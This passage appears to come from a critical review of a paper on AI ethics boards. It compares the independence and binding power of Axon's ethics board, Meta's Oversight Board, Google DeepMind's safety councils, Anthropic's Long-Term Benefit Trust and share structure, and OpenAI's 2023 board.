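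The 2019 board had also asked for an open, democratic process before any jurisdiction adopted the technology. Edmonton's police commission reviewed the trial in September 2025 and did not object, but Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on 2 December, the day the police and Axon announced the trial. The old board had meant to decide for itself when face matching was good enough to reconsider, but it was gone by then, and Axon made that judgement on its own.

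The trial produced few public results in its first months. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported in April 2026 that a fault had stopped all matching for a week, and that the police had asked for three more weeks to make up for it. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reported that records obtained by the broadcaster CBC raised privacy concerns, including over wording that could let the police share sensitive data. In April, the privacy commissioner was still reviewing the project and the police had not yet issued their own report, so outsiders could not check whether the cameras met the standard of accuracy and equal treatment that Axon's board had set in 2019.

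## Independence and binding power: Meta's Oversight Board and Anthropic's trust

Axon promised to consult its ethics board, broke the promise, and faced no legal consequences. A company can make such promises harder to break by putting the board outside its control or by giving the board's decisions legal force. Meta used a trust and a contract to do this, and Anthropic used a trust and a special share.

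### Boards inside and outside the company

An external board depends on the company for information. In 2021, Meta's Oversight Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal. Facebook had told the board that cross-check affected only a small number of decisions. According to documents leaked to the Wall Street Journal, the programme covered millions of users.

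Insiders, however, can lose their jobs. The journal version of the paper says Google fired the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2021, but Gebru had already left in December 2020. She had objected when Google wanted her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said she had been fired. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

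The two women jointly led a research team and did not sit on an ethics board, so their cases are evidence about dissenting employees in general. But members of an internal board are employees too, and the paper describes nothing about such boards that would protect them better.

Google DeepMind's two internal councils have some authority. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company must write a response plan when tests suggest that a model is close to a dangerous capability. Bodies such as the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council then approve the plan. Google can withdraw this authority at any time and doesn't publish the councils' votes, so outsiders can't tell how often either has held back a model.

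### How money and appointments reach Meta's board

Meta funds a purpose trust, which holds money for a stated purpose instead of for named beneficiaries. Meta appoints the trustees. The trust funds a limited liability company, which the trustees manage. The company hires the members of the Oversight Board, and the trustees formally appoint them. A contract obliges Meta to follow the board's rulings.

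In 2019, Meta put $130 million into the trust that funds its Oversight Board, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million. Schuett and colleagues prefer this kind of indirect funding because a company that pays a board directly can use the money as leverage. Board members reportedly earn six-figure salaries for part-time work, and Meta cannot stop those salaries after an unwelcome ruling. But the protection lasts only as long as the money, and board members know that Meta decides whether to add more.

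Meta had the most influence over appointments at the start, when it chose the trustees and the board's first co-chairs. A committee of board members now proposes new members. This arrangement is much more independent than Axon's, in which the company paid board members directly, but Meta still controls the trustees and the next payment.

### Rulings and recommendations

The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless following them would break the law. Its policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly.

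In 2023, the board reviewed a Facebook video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened political opponents with violence. Meta had left the video up as newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to remove it and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

The board had decided roughly 200 cases by the end of 2025, while Meta said that in December 2024 it was removing millions of pieces of content every day. The board's binding rulings therefore reach only a tiny fraction of Meta's moderation decisions, even if Meta applies them to identical posts. The board's recommendations can affect far more people, but Meta may reject them.

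In December 2025 the Oversight Board reported that Meta had acted on about 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations. That is a high share for advice with no legal force, but the figure counts a clearer notice to users the same as a major change of policy. A board that wants a high figure can also recommend things the company will probably accept.

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, including on immigration and gender identity, and cut back automated enforcement against less severe violations. These changes mattered more than any single case the board had decided. Meta may ask the board for advice on a policy, but it doesn't have to do so before changing one.

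The board at first welcomed the plan to rethink fact-checking, but in April 2025 it was much more critical. It wrote that Meta had announced the changes hastily, departed from its normal procedure and published nothing about any prior study of their effects on human rights. It made 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess those effects. In the same set of decisions, the board continued to judge cases under rules that Meta had just rewritten without it, overruling Meta on three posts from the British riots of 2024 and agreeing with its choice to leave up two videos about transgender people.

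According to the journal version of the paper, critics have at least implicitly accused the Oversight Board of ethics washing. They argue that it avoids controversial decisions, has never set out its approach to content moderation and measures its success badly.

The complaint that the board avoids controversy is weak. In 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but rejected the indefinite length. Its ruling on Hun Sen led Cambodia to ban the board's members from the country. The board usually answers the wider criticism by citing the recommendations Meta has adopted. These are fair evidence that the company has changed some of its conduct, but the critics distrust this kind of measure.

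Meta has obeyed rulings it disliked, so I would not call the board a sham. The better criticism is that the board's reputation may reassure people about decisions it has no part in. For a paper about AI risk, the most important of these is whether Meta releases a new AI model.

### How a board counts its votes

The Oversight Board decides by a majority of the members present. Counting only those present, rather than all members, makes a large difference, but many boards could adopt this rule without much thought.

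Suppose an ethics board has ten members and a quorum of six. If a decision needs a majority of all members, it needs six votes. If it needs only a majority of those present, four votes are enough when six or seven members attend, so 40% of the members can decide for the whole board. Under the stricter rule, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If seven members attend, six of them have to agree, which could stop the board from acting when several members are travelling.

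A small difference in wording can also decide a vote. Eight votes out of twelve, the split on Axon's taser drone, is 66.7%. That meets a two-thirds requirement but not a 67% requirement, which would take nine votes. Schuett and colleagues give 67% as an example of a qualified majority, but a company that means two-thirds should write "two-thirds".

Abstentions raise the same difficulty. If seven members attend and three abstain, a majority of those present is still four votes, so all four remaining members would have to agree, whereas a majority of the votes cast would be three. Meta's board avoids this problem in case deliberations by forbidding abstentions. It also bans proxy votes and requires eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings but only two days for remote ones, or less in an emergency.

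Schuett and colleagues also suggest that a contract could let a company's directors override the ethics board by the same majority that the ethics board reached. A unanimous ruling would then be very hard to overturn, which would give members a reason to seek agreement, but directors could easily undo any close decision they disliked.

### Contracts and shares

The journal version ranks rights attached to shares above contracts, because a company that breaks a contract usually only has to pay compensation. That is roughly the default in English and American law, but courts there can order a party to perform a contract when money would be a poor substitute. An ethics board loses no money when a company ignores its ruling, so compensation would be worth almost nothing, which is an argument for ordering performance. The parties can also state in the contract that they want this remedy. Twitter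 relied on such a clause in 2022 when it sued Elon Musk to make him complete his purchase of the company, and he completed it before the trial. In German law, performance is the normal remedy.

Whether a court would enforce a company's promise depends largely on what the company promised. A court can easily order a company to delete a post, but it would be far more reluctant to order one to run a careful safety process for years, because it would have to keep supervising the work. In 1997 Britain's House of Lords refused, partly for this reason, to make a supermarket chain keep a loss-making shop open, although its lease required it. A contract that barred a company from releasing a model until the board had voted would probably be easier to enforce than one that required it to take the board's advice seriously. The board would also need the right to sue, the money to do so and a court that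 could act before the release.

Shares have a different advantage. A shareholder's election of a director, where the shareholder has that right, takes effect without any action by the company. If the company disputes the election, a court in Delaware, where many American companies are registered, can decide who holds the seat. The paper ranks Anthropic's trust above Meta's board on enforceability, but the two bodies have power over different things. The trust can choose directors but cannot order the company to do anything, while Meta's board can decide a particular case but has no say over who directs Meta.

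### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees whom the company tries to insulate from any financial interest in it. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove directors. The number of directors it could elect was to grow as time passed and the company raised money.

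The trust can now elect four of the seven directors, a right it has had since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). One of those four seats became vacant when a director resigned in May and was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust's directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the charter of the time let the chief executive break a tie. Even if the rules stay the same, the trust can lose its majority by being slow to fill a seat.

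The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Before making an appointment, they must notify the directors' nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The notice gives management a chance to object, but not a veto.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described three ways to amend the trust arrangement. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. As a deliberate "failsafe" against the trustees, a supermajority of stockholders could make changes without the trustees' consent, with a threshold that would rise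 over time.

The supermajority override is also the main reason for the suspicion in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. If investors can assemble the required supermajority, the trustees may avoid any choice that would provoke them. Fortune (2026), in a comparison with OpenAI, described the investors' power under the heading "kill switch". Outsiders could not tell how serious the threat was, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. loops found no override in the company's charter, which let stockholders convert the trust's shares only with the trust's consent, and concluded that any override must be in the agreement itself.

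### The trust beside the founders

Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public and announced on 20 November that the sale had closed (Anthropic, 2026). The filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote, all together | Yes |
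| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' single share decides those elections on its own, and new stock cannot dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company.

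On paper, the trust's four directors can outvote the founders' three. They could therefore dismiss the current chief executive, Dario Amodei, but they probably could not keep him off the board of directors, because the founders could elect him to one of their own seats. Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement, so the majority may be less secure than it appears.

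The founders may also have a way around the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Neither the public nor the founders alone could do this, which makes the arrangement better than a simple management veto. But employees depend on the company for their pay and often own part of it, so they are not an obvious group to protect the public's interest against their employer.

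The trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If the trustees think a model is too dangerous to release, they can advise the company, or replace the directors they appointed and hope that the new ones act in time. The directors themselves now have a more direct route through the board's safety and risk committee, which Anthropic set up after a 2025 assessment found it had none. The committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, whom the trust appointed, and Chris Liddell, who loops infers was also appointed by the trust.

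Who the trustees are matters a great deal under this design. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' careers support this view. They may be excellent at spotting a badly run company, but it is less clear that they would recognise a dangerous model when the executives said it was safe.

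The journal version calls the trust's design "highly commendable". I think its legal form deserves that praise, because no other ethics board in the paper can choose a company's directors. But the trust has never publicly used this power against the founders, and OpenAI's history suggests what could happen if it did.

### OpenAI's directors in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit's directors had full legal power over the chief executive. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and investors had no vote. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

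The decision to remove Altman was highly enforceable, but it lasted only five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. The directors had given almost no explanation, so few people outside could defend them. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, though the journal version says that the directors had to resign. A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

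OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff work for his replacement. Anthropic's trust would face the same threat if its directors dismissed a popular founder. Anthropic also depends on a few large suppliers for computing power. Zinner notes that their contracts give them rights that their non-voting shares do not, though there is no sign that any of them has used those rights to pressure the company.

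Public officials can make a company's promises harder to abandon. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can go to court over them. But these commitments may not last, and Fortune quoted a critic who would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask to modify the agreement if its structure got in the way of going public.
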